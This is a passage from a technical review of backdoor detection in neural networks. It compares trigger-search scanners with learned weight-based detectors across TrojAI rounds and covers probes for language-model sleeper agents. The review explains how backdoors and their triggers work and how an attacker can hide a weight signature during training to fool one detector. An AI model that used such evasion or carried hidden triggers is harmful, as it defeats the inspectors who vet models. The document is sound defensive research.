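Detectors can also miss weak backdoors, which matter because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may be satisfied if it works only occasionally. Reese and colleagues tested the four best detectors from the April 2024 language-model round on 12 models with weaker backdoors. All four had a perfect AUC on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, but their results on the weaker ones varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, however, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC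 by less than 0.05.

A failed search is weak evidence that a model is clean if the same search often fails on backdoored models. In the reflection tests, Neural Cleanse found nothing in 15 of the 20 backdoored models and 15 of the 20 clean ones, so a failed search was no evidence either way. In the composite tests, K-Arm passed 17 of the 20 backdoored models and 19 of the 20 clean ones. If an inspector initially put the chance of a composite backdoor at 10%, a pass from K-Arm would lower it only to 9%.

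ABS with EX-RAY passed 3 of the 20 backdoored models and 17 of the 20 clean ones, so a pass would lower the same 10% chance of a backdoor to about 2%. That is useful reassurance, but only about composite backdoors. The inspector does not know how often the search misses a kind of trigger that nobody has tested, and for those triggers a pass could be as uninformative as a Neural Cleanse pass is about reflection triggers.

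## What a detector's score can explain

A learned detector can score a model even when a trigger search finds nothing in it. But an inspector who has only a score of 0.97 cannot tell the supplier which input to try or which wrong answer to expect. Reese and colleagues include a statement by a TrojAI team from Perspecta and Indiana University Bloomington that develops such detectors. The team says weight-based methods "do not provide explicit evidence of backdoors, such as the trigger itself". The methods give only a probability or a level of confidence, which the team says can make it hard to prove tampering or understand the threat.

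The score also has meaning only in relation to the reference models. A score of 0.97 means that the suspect model looks more like the backdoored reference models than the clean ones on whatever features the detector learned to compare, which may have little to do with backdoors. If the backdoored reference models had longer training runs than the clean ones, the detector could have learned to recognise long training. A detector trained on different reference models might give the same suspect model a low score.

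A score based on weights also ignores anything outside the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes attackers who add a hidden branch to the network's structure, which can survive complete retraining. Guardian, a scanner from the company Protect AI, looks for such branches in public models, along with other threats. In its first six months, it examined 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models. No public analysis had shown that an attacker could activate any of the flagged branches, so Childress and colleagues call them suspicious, not confirmed. Guardian matches known patterns and is not a learned detector, but its users also get a warning without a trigger.

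### Explaining the detector

An inspector can often explain why a detector gave a certain score. For the linear detector, a probability of 0.97 corresponds to a weighted sum of about 3.5, and the inspector could list how much each of the 1,000 chosen weights contributed to that sum. The list would fully explain the score, but not what the suspect model will do or when, because nobody knows what each weight does in the network.

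The tensor rankings have the same limitation. The ranking that Huster and colleagues use to choose tensors shows where in the network the signal is. They compute it before seeing the suspect model, so every suspect model of the same design gets the same ranking. It could direct a researcher to a layer worth studying, but it does not show how that layer responds to a trigger. The tensor norms also carry some signal, but Huster and colleagues write that they lack "a strong justification for why these particular features should be effective".

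TrojAI's testers used decision trees to study when detectors fail. They trained a tree to predict whether a given detector would judge a test model correctly, based on facts such as the model's number of classes and type of trigger. They then calculated Shapley values, which estimate how much each fact contributes to a prediction. For round 11, they analysed 96 detectors from six teams. The detectors were right about 76% of the time on models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on models with more.

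These results can help an inspector decide how much to trust a detector, but they describe the detector, not the suspect model. In round 4, one team's detectors were more sensitive to a low number of classes and another's to a high number, which Reese and colleagues attribute to the teams' different methods. Some of the results also depend on facts an inspector does not have, such as the kind of trigger in the suspect model. The round 11 detectors, for example, did much worse on backdoored models that had no photo-filter trigger.

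A detector can explain more if it measures behaviour. Another TrojAI team studied game-playing agents in a world with lava and measured how small changes in what an agent sees would affect its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. The team used ordinary game positions without a trigger. A classifier trained on these measurements had an AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 in a later round with new environments. In one example, lava reduced a clean agent's tendency to move forward but not a backdoored agent's. An inspector who found this would know something about what the agent might do, and others could repeat the measurement. The inspector would still not know the trigger, and the classifier's score might depend on measurements other than this one.

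### Finding the target in the last layer

One statistical test can name the target class without finding the trigger. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, start from how training changes a classifier's last layer. Each class has a row of weights there, one for each feature. A training example with features *h* changes the row for class *i* by

Δ*w*ᵢ = η(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)*h*

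where η sets the size of the step, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the example has the label *i* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class *i*. The term in brackets is positive only for examples labelled *i*. A normal class's row therefore gains multiples of its own class's features and loses multiples of the other classes' features.

The target's row is different because the attacker has put the target's label on images from every class. Suppose a stop sign has features (2, 0, 1), the model gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.1, and η is 0.1. Training on a correctly labelled stop sign changes the speed-limit row by (−0.02, 0, −0.01). If the attacker relabels the sign as a speed limit, the change is (0.18, 0, 0.09), plus the effect of the sticker's features. The sticker covers only a small part of the sign, so most of the sign's features remain. In most image classifiers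 these features are never negative, so the poisoned images raise the average weight in the target's row.

The test averages each row and calculates

*Q* = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

If the largest average is 0.030, the second largest 0.016 and the smallest 0.010, *Q* is 0.014 / 0.020 = 0.7. For a model with eight classes, a *Q* above 0.468 indicates that the largest average is an outlier at the 90% confidence level, and the class with that average is the suspected target.

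Fields and colleagues tried this on 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI. For patch triggers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Photo-filter triggers were harder to detect. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of clean models, the share of backdoored models missed was 2% according to the paper's text but 16% according to its table of error rates.

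Knowing the target class could let an inspector with a 43-class traffic-sign model search for a trigger for one class instead of 43. But identifying the target meets only part of the definition of interpretable evidence. Anyone can recalculate the row averages and confirm that one row is unusual, but this wouldn't show that any input makes the model misbehave.

The test can also miss the target. In one age classifier, the target's row had an unusually low average before the attack, which didn't raise it enough to make it stand out. The argument also depends on the trigger working on every class, since a source-specific backdoor adds features from only one class to the target's row. An attacker who knows about the test can penalise a high average during training. In an experiment on traffic signs, this hid the outlier but lowered ordinary accuracy from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success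 rate from 99.1% to 98.3%. It also left many of the target's weights at nearly the same small negative value, which a person could see on a graph.

Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the same sign in classifiers that judged whether code was vulnerable or whether two pieces of code did the same thing. They plotted the distribution of weights for each class, as Fields and colleagues had done for some of their models. They found no shift in the target class's weights, even in models whose backdoors nearly always worked.

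They suggest that larger models spread the backdoor over more weights and that triggers in code, such as a renamed variable, require smaller changes. The first explanation does not fit all their results, because they still saw no major shift in some models where they had frozen everything except the last layer, so the backdoor had to be in that layer. The shift may also be absent because language models often have negative features, which the argument for image classifiers rules out.

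### Looking for the backdoor inside the model

Explaining the suspect model itself requires knowing what happens inside it when the trigger appears. One TrojAI study recorded which internal units switched on as a backdoored classifier processed 2,500 images of a pedestrian-crossing sign, with and without a photo filter as the trigger. The filtered and clean signs looked similar to the human eye, but the activation patterns common in the filtered images were almost completely different from those common in the clean ones. The researchers needed the triggered images to make this comparison, and they concluded that such explanations require access to the training and test images as well as the model.

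Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute tried to find a backdoor feature in a language model with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable idea, and some features in this study did seem to correspond to ideas such as quantity or music.

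The researchers used one clean and one backdoored question-answering model. The backdoored model answered "playfully" whenever that word, the trigger, appeared in the text. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers in both models. They then collected Wikipedia passages with "playfully", passages with the equally common but harmless word "talkative", and a random sample of other passages.

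To keep differences in subject from affecting the result, they looked only at features active on neutral words, such as a year or a city's name. They measured the overlap between two sets of features by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. For example, if two passages each activate four features and share two, the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. A backdoor feature should reduce the overlap between passages with "playfully" and ordinary passages more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. "Talkative" should have no such effect.

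The overlap was lower in several layers of the backdoored model, but it was also lower on harmless passages alone, so the researchers could not attribute the difference to the trigger. The study covered only one pair of models and gave the sparse autoencoders no guidance about what to look for, so it does not rule out that they can find backdoor features. Even a clear result would have depended on knowing the word "playfully" in advance.

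### Probes trained on triggered inputs

Linear probes gave clearer results. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers while the model processes an input. The same institute trained probes on 40 language models built for TrojAI's April 2024 round, each with one or more backdoors that produced a fixed piece of text. For each backdoor and layer, the researchers calculated

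*u* = mean of *h* when the backdoor is active − mean of *h* when it is not

where *h* is the list of internal numbers at the last token of the input. The backdoor counted as active if the input contained the trigger and the target text appeared within the next 50 tokens. For a new input, the probe's score is *u* · *h*, which is high if the model's internal state resembles its state when the backdoor is active.

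The researchers took the best AUC among the layers for each backdoor, which gave a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. The probes rank inputs to a model that already has a backdoor, so these figures are not comparable with those for the detectors described earlier, which rank models. Choosing the best layer on the test data makes the results look slightly better than they would in use.

A probe might recognise only the trigger's last word. To test for this, the researchers ended the harmless inputs with that word too. Probes on the model's initial representation of the input did no better than guessing, but performance rose over the next few layers and levelled off after the fourth. This suggests the first few layers combine the words of the trigger into a signal that the later layers use.

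The position of the target text during training made the largest difference. The mean best AUC was 0.998 when the text came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere after the trigger. The second figure may be lower because the probe had to detect the trigger and also predict whether the text would appear within 50 tokens.

These probes can help explain a backdoor that someone has already found, but training them required examples of the trigger activating the backdoor, which an inspector with an unknown model does not have.

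Other probes can be trained without the trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a language model that behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and misbehaves when it gives 2024. They trained probes on contrasting pairs of prompts that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), such probes reached an AUC above 0.99 at detecting when the model was about to misbehave. A probe like this could warn the operator of a deployed model. But it has nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger, so an inspector cannot use it to choose which inputs to try.

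Probes also have a theoretical limit. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers triggers that behave like a pseudorandom function, a rule whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficiently trained probe can recognise new examples of such a trigger better than by guessing, however complex the probe is. This is a worst case, and a fixed word or phrase is much easier to learn.

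### Why a score of 0.95 may not mean 95%

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match the actual frequency of backdoors, so that, for example, about 95% of the models it scores near 0.95 have one. A high AUC does not guarantee this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. In TrojAI's round 16, the linear detector had an AUC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than answering 0.5 every time. A few confident errors can have this effect. Giving a backdoored model a probability of 0.001 results in a cross-entropy of 6.9 for that model, so one such error in ten models adds 0.69 to the average even if the other nine answers are perfect.

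A detector can also give confident scores when it has stopped working. In round 13, the linear detector had an AUC of 0.52 and a cross-entropy of 1.14. A version that did not subtract the base model's weights ranked the models about equally badly, with an AUC of 0.55, but its cross-entropy was only 0.71. The standard version's scores were essentially guesses but much more confident, and an inspector who saw only one of them would have had no warning.

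Some scores also reflect the TrojAI teams' habit of avoiding extreme probabilities. If a team capped its scores at 0.95, every model that would otherwise have scored higher would get 0.95, whatever the real chance of a backdoor.

An inspector can check calibration by taking labelled models that were not used to train the detector, grouping them by score, and counting how many in each group have backdoors. Huster and colleagues did something similar when they tuned their detector, choosing the setting with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out reference models. This works only if the suspect models resemble the reference models, and it did not prevent the poor results in rounds 13 and 16.

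Even a well-calibrated score depends on how common backdoors are. About half of TrojAI's models had one, so a score of 0.95 there means the evidence raised the odds of a backdoor from 1:1 to 19:1. If only one in 100 models in a public repository had a backdoor, the same evidence would raise the odds from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of about 16%.

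## Is the learned detector more accurate?

A recovered trigger is better evidence than a classifier's score, so the case for learned detectors depends largely on their accuracy. If they were clearly more accurate, an inspector who insisted on seeing a trigger would miss more backdoors or raise more false alarms. Some published comparisons find learned detectors more accurate, and others find trigger reconstruction more accurate. In most of them, the developers of the winning method ran the test.

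### MNTD against Neural Cleanse

Xu and colleagues report the comparison most favourable to learned detectors. They tested their own detector, MNTD, against their own implementation of Neural Cleanse. Each cell gives MNTD's AUC, then Neural Cleanse's.

| Attack | Digits | Photographs | Spoken commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch or short sound | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.54 | 1.00 / 0.91 |
| Faint overlay | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.95 / 0.57 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
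| All-to-all | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.99 / 0.52 | |
| Parameter attack | 1.00 / 0.50 or less | 0.99 / 0.53 | |
| Latent attack | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.93 / 0.84 | |

MNTD did better in all 12 tests. Neural Cleanse could not be used in the tests on electricity records and film reviews because those tasks have only two classes.

Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger and a single target class, but five of the 12 tests used faint overlays or all-to-all backdoors, which fall outside those assumptions. These five results are good evidence that MNTD works on a wider range of attacks, but not that it is better at finding the backdoors Neural Cleanse was designed for.

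The other seven tests used small triggers, and MNTD was still much more accurate, with an average AUC of 0.97 against at most 0.74. The weakest results for Neural Cleanse are hard to explain. Its AUC on photographs was 0.54, although the patches covered no more than 25 of the 1,024 pixels, and in the UNICORN tests it correctly classified 95% of models when the trigger was a patch.

The models' low accuracy may be part of the reason. The photograph classifiers that Xu and colleagues inspected classified only about 61% of ordinary test images correctly. If a model confuses classes that easily, small patches may be enough to push its predictions into several of them, so that the planted trigger no longer stands out. The digit and speech classifiers were right 98% and 83% of the time, and Neural Cleanse did much better on most of them. But low accuracy does not explain why Neural Cleanse did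 no better than guessing on the parameter attack on digits.

MNTD also had the advantage of training on models similar to the test models. Its 4,096 reference models had the same task and network design as the models in the main tests, and nearly the same random procedure chose the attacks for both groups, although no exact combination of settings appeared in both. This was fair, because every learned detector needs suitable reference models, but the main results apply to an inspector who can guess the kind of attack about that accurately. Neural Cleanse had only clean inputs, and K-Arm and other searches later improved on this early method.

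Learned detectors have improved too. On small photographs, Huang and colleagues report an AUC of 1.00 for BPROM with both patch and overlay triggers, compared with 0.92 and 0.955 for MNTD. The MNTD figures match those Xu and colleagues published for their own models, so the two detectors may not have been tested on the same models. The comparison also covers only learned detectors, so it does not show how much work it takes to recover a trigger.

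### The opposite result

The EX-RAY paper compares its method with MNTD on composite and reflection attacks, which use a second object or a faint reflection as the trigger. Each test had 20 clean and 20 backdoored classifiers. MNTD correctly classified 73% of the models in the composite test and 58% in the reflection test. ABS, a trigger search, correctly classified 85% in both tests when EX-RAY filtered natural triggers out of its results.

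The composite result is 34 correct verdicts out of 40 against 29 for MNTD, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reflection result, 34 against 23, is less likely to be. The triggers also put MNTD at a disadvantage, because its usual reference models contain only fixed patterns that replace or tint some pixels. Xu and colleagues had similarly tested Neural Cleanse on attacks it was not built for.

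Whether the learned detector is more accurate also depends on whether the trigger search is filtered. In the composite test, all three trigger searches did worse than MNTD when unfiltered, but at least slightly better than MNTD with the EX-RAY filter.

The same developers report that teams tried many published detectors, including MNTD, during TrojAI's second, third and fourth rounds. All of these detectors except K-Arm did worse than ABS with EX-RAY.

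### The same TrojAI rounds, side by side

TrojAI allows a fairer comparison because the developers of neither kind of detector built the models. Reese and colleagues report the results for weight analysis and trigger inversion in separate chapters, one of which labels the rounds mostly by number and the other by task and date. Matching the labels gives four rounds in which both kinds of detector have an AUC and at least some of the trigger-inversion results come from an actual trigger search.

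| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger search |
|---|---|---|
| 9, three language tasks, January 2022 | Histograms 0.77 | 0.92, 0.85 and 0.75 |
| 10, object detection, August 2022 | Linear detector 0.96, histograms 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification, September 2022 | Linear detector 0.99, histograms 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 13, object detection, February 2023 | Linear detector 0.52, layer statistics 0.75 | 0.93 |

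The histogram detector is a neural network that takes as input the distribution of weights and eigenvalues in each layer. The three trigger-search figures for round 9 come from three different teams.

Round 10 suited weight analysis because its 144 training models had only two designs, were all for a single dataset, and had been fine-tuned by the testers from public models. The linear detector could therefore subtract the public models' weights, which raised its AUC from 0.90 to 0.96.

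ODSCAN, the trigger search that matched it, came from a team led by Purdue University. Object detectors are difficult to search because they propose many boxes in each picture and label every one. The search has to cover which object to attack, which class to turn it into, and which boxes should change. ABS and Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model, but the round allowed ten minutes.

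ODSCAN first picks the pairs of classes most likely to be involved in an attack. It places a trial trigger near an object and adjusts it for a few steps to push every box towards the target class. It then continues with only the boxes that respond most strongly. It also restricts the trigger to a polygon, since a patch is the most practical trigger for a physical object. This brought the time down to a few hundred seconds. The standard version had an AUC of 0.951 in round 10, and the 0.96 in the table is for a version the team customised for the round.

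Weight analysis was clearly more accurate than trigger search in round 11. The linear detector had an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.86 for the trigger search. Out of 100 pairs of a backdoored and a clean model, the linear detector would rank the clean model as more suspicious in about one, and the trigger search in about 14. The linear detector was trained on 288 models of three designs, about 96 of each. Most of its success did not depend on subtraction, since its AUC was still 0.97 without it.

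However, the 0.86 may understate how well a trigger search could have done. That score came from a team at SRI International, and there is no result from the Purdue team, which had the strongest record in trigger search. The best rival to the linear detector in that round had an AUC of 0.96, but Reese and colleagues do not say what kind of detector it was. If it was a trigger search, the linear detector's lead over trigger search falls to 0.03.

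In round 13 the order reversed. These models also came from public starting points, so a shared starting point is not enough for weight analysis to succeed. Subtracting the starting point did not help the linear detector, whose AUC was 0.52 with subtraction and 0.55 without. The round had 121 training models across several datasets and three designs, or about 40 per design, while Huster and colleagues found that the linear detector generally needs about 50. The triggers in the test models also differed from those in the training models.

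ODSCAN is not trained on examples of backdoored models, so these changes affected it less. Its AUC was 0.93, well ahead of the runner-up's 0.76. Its developers say that round 10 favoured detectors trained on reference models and that round 13 was harder because of its variety. They had an interest in saying so, but the linear detector's scores in the two rounds fit their explanation.

The table also shows large differences within each family, so a detector's family alone is not enough to predict its score. In round 9, the three trigger searches scored from 0.75 to 0.92, and in round 11, the two kinds of weight analysis scored from 0.68 to 0.99. In ODSCAN's own tests on 594 object-detection models, it was right about 94% of the time, while image-classification scanners adapted to the task averaged 61%.

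AUC does not measure calibration, which followed a similar pattern. The linear detector had the lower cross-entropy in round 11, at 0.10 against 0.48. The trigger search did better in round 10, at 0.17 against 0.26, and in round 13, at 0.28 against 1.14. Trigger searches can be badly overconfident too. One from a team at Indiana University Bloomington had a cross-entropy of 6.19 in round 2, far worse than answering 0.5 every time.

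### An outside test on sentiment models

The developers of a detector know how to make it perform well, and they may put less work into the detectors they compare it with. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested three detectors that other people had designed. It used 140 models from TrojAI's ninth round that classified text as positive or negative. Half of the models had backdoors.

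Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and dynamic bound-scaling (DBS), were trigger searches, and the researchers used the developers' released software for both. The third was a random forest that used five statistics for each layer, a design that had won the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge.

| Detector | Clean models classified correctly | Backdoored models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
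| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Weight classifier | 100% | 69% |

PICCOLO caught 57 of the 70 backdoored models and wrongly flagged three clean ones. The weight classifier caught 48 and wrongly flagged none. DBS also caught 48 but wrongly flagged 12. PICCOLO therefore classified about 89% of all the models correctly, the weight classifier about 84% and DBS about 76%.

The weight classifier was clearly better than DBS, since it caught as many backdoored models without any false alarms. The comparison with PICCOLO is less clear, because each figure depends on a threshold. With a lower threshold, the weight classifier might have caught more backdoored models but raised some false alarms. Yan and colleagues do not give an AUC, which would settle the comparison.

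Which detector is better could also depend on how rare backdoors are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models in a repository have one. At these rates, PICCOLO would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag about 42 clean models. The weight classifier would catch about seven and flag no clean models. But its test included only 70 clean models, too few to show that its advantage on clean models is real. Finding no false alarms among 70 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4%, which is roughly PICCOLO's rate.

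PICCOLO can also flag a model without finding a working trigger, so an inspector might have had one to show the supplier for fewer than 81% of the backdoored models.

### Trigger-inversion results without a trigger

The TrojAI results have the same problem on a larger scale. Reese and colleagues list 30 results from 17 rounds under trigger inversion, but some of these results come from methods that do not recover a trigger.

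The clearest case is the classifier trained on the sensitivities of game-playing agents. It is labeled as trigger search, but Reese and colleagues acknowledge in their description of the method that it does not explicitly invert a trigger. It is a learned detector, with a listed AUC of 1.00 in two rounds. The linear detector had AUCs of 1.00 and 0.89 in the same rounds. A reader who relied on the label would count the second round as a win for trigger search, although both detectors were learned.

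Two more of the 30 results come from the April 2024 round on large language models. One is from BAIT, the Purdue team's scanner, which works without the trigger and recovers the text the attacker wanted the model to produce. The other matches the result of a method that looks for text the model has memorised unusually well.

Two other results are for malware detectors, with AUCs of 0.99 and 0.71. The chapter doesn't describe a trigger search for malware, so it is unclear what produced these results. Layer statistics had almost the same AUCs in those rounds, 0.99 and 0.72.

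Without these six results, 24 remain, from 12 rounds, and the last of those rounds is the object-detection round of February 2023.

### Searches that end in a classifier

Some methods both reconstruct triggers and train a classifier. TopoTrigger, from the SRI team, searches an image classifier for patches that could be triggers. It favours compact patches over scattered pixels and runs several times to find varied candidates. A second classifier is trained to predict whether the model has a backdoor from the candidates' shape and colour and how well they change the model's answers. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. The method gives an inspector a pattern to test, but its verdict still depends on the reference models used to train the second classifier.

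Adding a learned step to a search can make it much more accurate. EX-RAY tested the SRI team's detector on models from TrojAI's second round. The detector was right about 86% of the time with its trained classifier, but 54% of the time when the best simple cut-off replaced the classifier.

But a learned detector is not always more accurate than a hand-designed rule. The EX-RAY paper compares its rule with a random forest trained on measurements of the network's internal values and outputs to tell natural triggers from planted ones. EX-RAY was more accurate in all six tests on TrojAI models, with accuracy between 81% and 88%, while the forest's was between 56% and 82%.

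The SRI team found that triggered inputs could also improve weight analysis. In round 11, its histogram detector had an AUC of 0.68 when it used the weights and 0.90 when it used their gradients, which show how the weights would change in response to a set of triggered inputs. In round 12, on malware, the same change raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.91. Using gradients did not help in round 13, where the AUC was 0.51, possibly because the inputs failed to activate the backdoors.

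These hybrids suggest that an inspector may not have to give up evidence to gain accuracy. A detector can use a learned classifier to judge whether a model is backdoored and still output the pattern it found. Unlike a search alone, however, such a detector needs reference models.

### "Arguably the most successful approach"

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. The first part of this conclusion is well supported. The Purdue team's AUC was between 0.90 and 0.96 in all 11 rounds for which it has results, from June 2020 to February 2023. These rounds covered image classification, language tasks and object detection. No weight-analysis method has been as consistent. The linear detector's AUC was sometimes higher, reaching 1.00, but it fell as low as 0.52.

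That record partly reflects one team's skill. The Indiana team's trigger-inversion results from eight of the same rounds ranged from 0.61 to 0.95. There is also little to compare the record with, because the programme's own tables include no weight-analysis results from the first eight rounds.

The claim about larger models has weaker support. After February 2023, every result listed under trigger inversion comes from game-playing agents, malware detectors or large language models. In these cases, the methods either recovered no trigger or it is unclear what kind of methods they were. Many of the malware detectors were small networks. The main evidence for the claim is therefore one object-detection round and a language-model scanner that recovers the target text.

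None of these comparisons gives both families the same resources. A fair test would use the best current method from each family on the same hidden models, with the same computing time, and would let the trigger search use the labelled reference models to set its thresholds. Until someone runs such a test, the results suggest that a learned detector may be more accurate when the inspector has many reference models that closely resemble the suspect model, but not that methods producing interpretable evidence are less accurate in general. Round 11 is the best example of the learned detector's advantage, where it led by up to 0.13 in AUC. In round 13, where the reference models were a poor match, the trigger search led by 0.18 or more.

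## Do the results carry over to unfamiliar models?

A benchmark score applies only to models like those in the benchmark. A backdoor detector with an AUC of 0.96 on TrojAI's object-detection models will probably do about as well on other object-detection models that the same testers build with the same datasets and kinds of trigger. A model from an unfamiliar source may differ in all of these respects. NIST's hidden test sets prevent teams from tuning their detectors to the specific models in the test, but the testers usually made the hidden models in much the same way as the published ones.

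A learned detector is limited by the reference models it was trained on, but it will return a score for any model of the right format, even one unlike any of them.

Reese and colleagues say that trigger searches assume a small trigger with a consistent effect and need careful tuning. Settings that suit one set of models may not suit another. For example, K-Arm's size limit of 300 pixels is 29% of a 32 × 32 image but only 0.6% of a 224 × 224 image. A patch covering 5% of the larger image has about 2,500 pixels, so a search with that limit would reject it.

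An inspector without suitable reference models can sometimes use the suspect model to create models to compare it with. One TrojAI method trains several "student" models to copy the suspect model's answers, then tests whether the students' weights differ unusually in size from the suspect model's. Reese and colleagues call it one of the most successful methods for inspectors with little data but give no score for it.

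### Running detectors on other rounds

TrojAI's testers ran detectors from each of rounds 2, 3 and 4 on models from the other two. All three rounds involved image classification. The testers could not include other tasks because each detector worked on only one kind of data and task. A later attempt to run old detectors on round 11 models, which were also image classifiers, failed because the detectors could not load models made with newer software.

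The table summarises the results for the three teams with the best detectors. One team was from the chip designer Arm and the University of California, San Diego (UCSD).

| Submitted to | Team | Round 2 models | Round 3 models | Round 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Purdue | Good | Slight success | Poor |
| Round 2 | SRI | Good | Slight success | Slight success |
| Round 3 | Purdue | Good for several versions | Good | Poor |
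| Round 3 | SRI | Slightly better than Arm–UCSD | Slightly worse than Arm–UCSD | Slightly better than Arm–UCSD |
| Round 3 | Arm–UCSD | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Round 4 | Purdue | Good for some versions | Fair for some versions | Good |
| Round 4 | SRI | Poor | Poor | Good |

The Purdue team's round 4 detectors also worked on models from rounds 2 and 3, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme. But the team had already worked on those rounds, so the models were not unfamiliar. An inspector more often has to judge models newer than the detector, and Reese and colleagues report no detector from rounds 2 or 3 that did well on round 4. This may be partly because the testers supplied fewer clean images in round 4, which makes it easier for a search to find false triggers.

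The results slightly favour trigger search. The Purdue team relied on it and had the best record on other rounds. The SRI team used a trained classifier to judge the triggers it found, and did poorly on the older models in its last attempt. With so few teams, however, the difference may reflect their skill or priorities rather than their methods.

The testers measured cross-entropy, so it is also hard to tell why the detectors failed. Suppose a detector gives backdoored models a score of 0.9 and clean models 0.2 in one round, but in the next round gives backdoored models 0.9 and clean models 0.6. It still scores every backdoored model above every clean one, so its AUC is 1.0, but its cross-entropy is much worse. An inspector who flags everything above 0.5 would now flag every clean model. Some of the detectors that failed on other rounds may have needed only a new threshold, but an inspector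 needs labelled models of the new kind to set one.

### Signs of overfitting

The testers also compared the round 4 detectors' scores on the training, test and holdout models. A detector that had memorised its training models would score much higher on them than on the test or holdout models. If a team had learned about the test set through repeated submissions, its detector would score higher on the test models than on the holdout models.

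Trigger search can also overfit. After a poor first attempt, the Purdue team submitted three detectors that did very well on the training models but badly on both hidden sets. Its next detector did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and met the round's target. The SRI team's last detector improved in the same way.

A trigger search can overfit because it has many settings, such as how large a trigger to allow and how often the trigger must work. A team that tries enough combinations on the same models will find some that work well on those models by chance.

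In the cases the testers examined, detectors did not score significantly better on the test models than on the holdout models. This suggests that the limits on submissions worked and that the leaderboard scores were fair estimates of performance on similar models. It does not show how well the detectors would work on different kinds of models.

Combining detectors helps only partly with unfamiliar models. In 10 of the first 11 rounds, counting a trial round, a combination of each team's best detector had a lower cross-entropy than the best single detector. In round 4, combining detectors lowered the cross-entropy from 0.32 to 0.23. But the testers fitted each combination to models from the same round, and Reese and colleagues report that combined detectors gave mixed results on holdout models.

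### Which differences matter

The testers used decision trees to study which properties of a model were associated with more detector errors. For most rounds, they analysed only detectors with an AUC of at least 0.85. The table shows some of the larger differences in the share of correct verdicts. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights.

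| Round | Easier models | Harder models |
|---|---|---|
| 6, sentiment | Fewer than 94 epochs: 89% | 94 or more: 81% |
| 9, three language tasks | 26 or more epochs: 97% | Fewer than 26: 84% |
| 10, object detection | Fewer than 4 epochs: 94% | 4 or more: 75% |
| 10, object detection | Learning rate above 0.0000003: 85% | That rate or lower: 68% |
| 22, Windows malware | Learning rate below 0.001: 61% | 0.001 or higher: 50% |
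| 11, image classification (one team) | ResNet-50 design: 95% | MobileNet design: 67% |
| 15, question answering | MobileBERT design: 94% | TinyRoBERTa design: 74% |
| 8, question answering | No phrase trigger: 89% | Phrase trigger: 77% |
| 9, three language tasks | All other models: 86% | Phrase trigger in a model that labels names: 32% |

The kind of trigger made the largest difference. In round 9, the detectors, which were among the best in the round, missed about two-thirds of the backdoors with a phrase trigger in models that label names. A failure like this can go unnoticed in an overall score because such models made up only about 4% of the verdicts.

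The effects of training were inconsistent. Longer training was associated with more errors in rounds 6, 10 and 13, but with fewer in rounds 4 and 9. A low learning rate was associated with more errors in round 10, as was a high one in round 22. In round 7, neither the learning rate nor the number of epochs mattered much. Among the malware rounds, detectors did worse on deeper networks in round 12 but on shallower ones in round 17. An inspector therefore cannot use these results to predict how a detector will do on a new kind of model.

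Reese and colleagues conclude that detectors are often insensitive to which well-known network design a model uses, though rounds 11 and 15 were exceptions. This is limited evidence about unfamiliar designs. In round 11, for example, the teams had training models of all three designs in the test. MNTD was tested on designs absent from its reference models, which is closer to what an inspector faces with a new design, and it reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.90.

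In Round 13, the Purdue team's trigger-search detectors were insensitive to the dataset and to most properties of the trigger. Detectors from the team that used layer statistics were sensitive to the colour of the trigger and to two of the datasets, one of video-game street scenes and one of circuit boards. This fits the idea that a learned detector depends more than trigger search does on the range of its reference models. But the testers had to relax their entry standard to include the layer-statistics detectors, and less accurate detectors may be more sensitive in general.

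The percentages are also less certain than the published margins of error suggest. Those margins were calculated as if every verdict were independent, but many detectors judged the same models. In round 9, the 97% for models trained for at least 26 epochs comes from 75 verdicts by 25 detectors, so it covers only about three models. The models also differed in many ways at once. The testers calculated that round 4 allowed about 900 million combinations of settings, but they could analyse only around 300.

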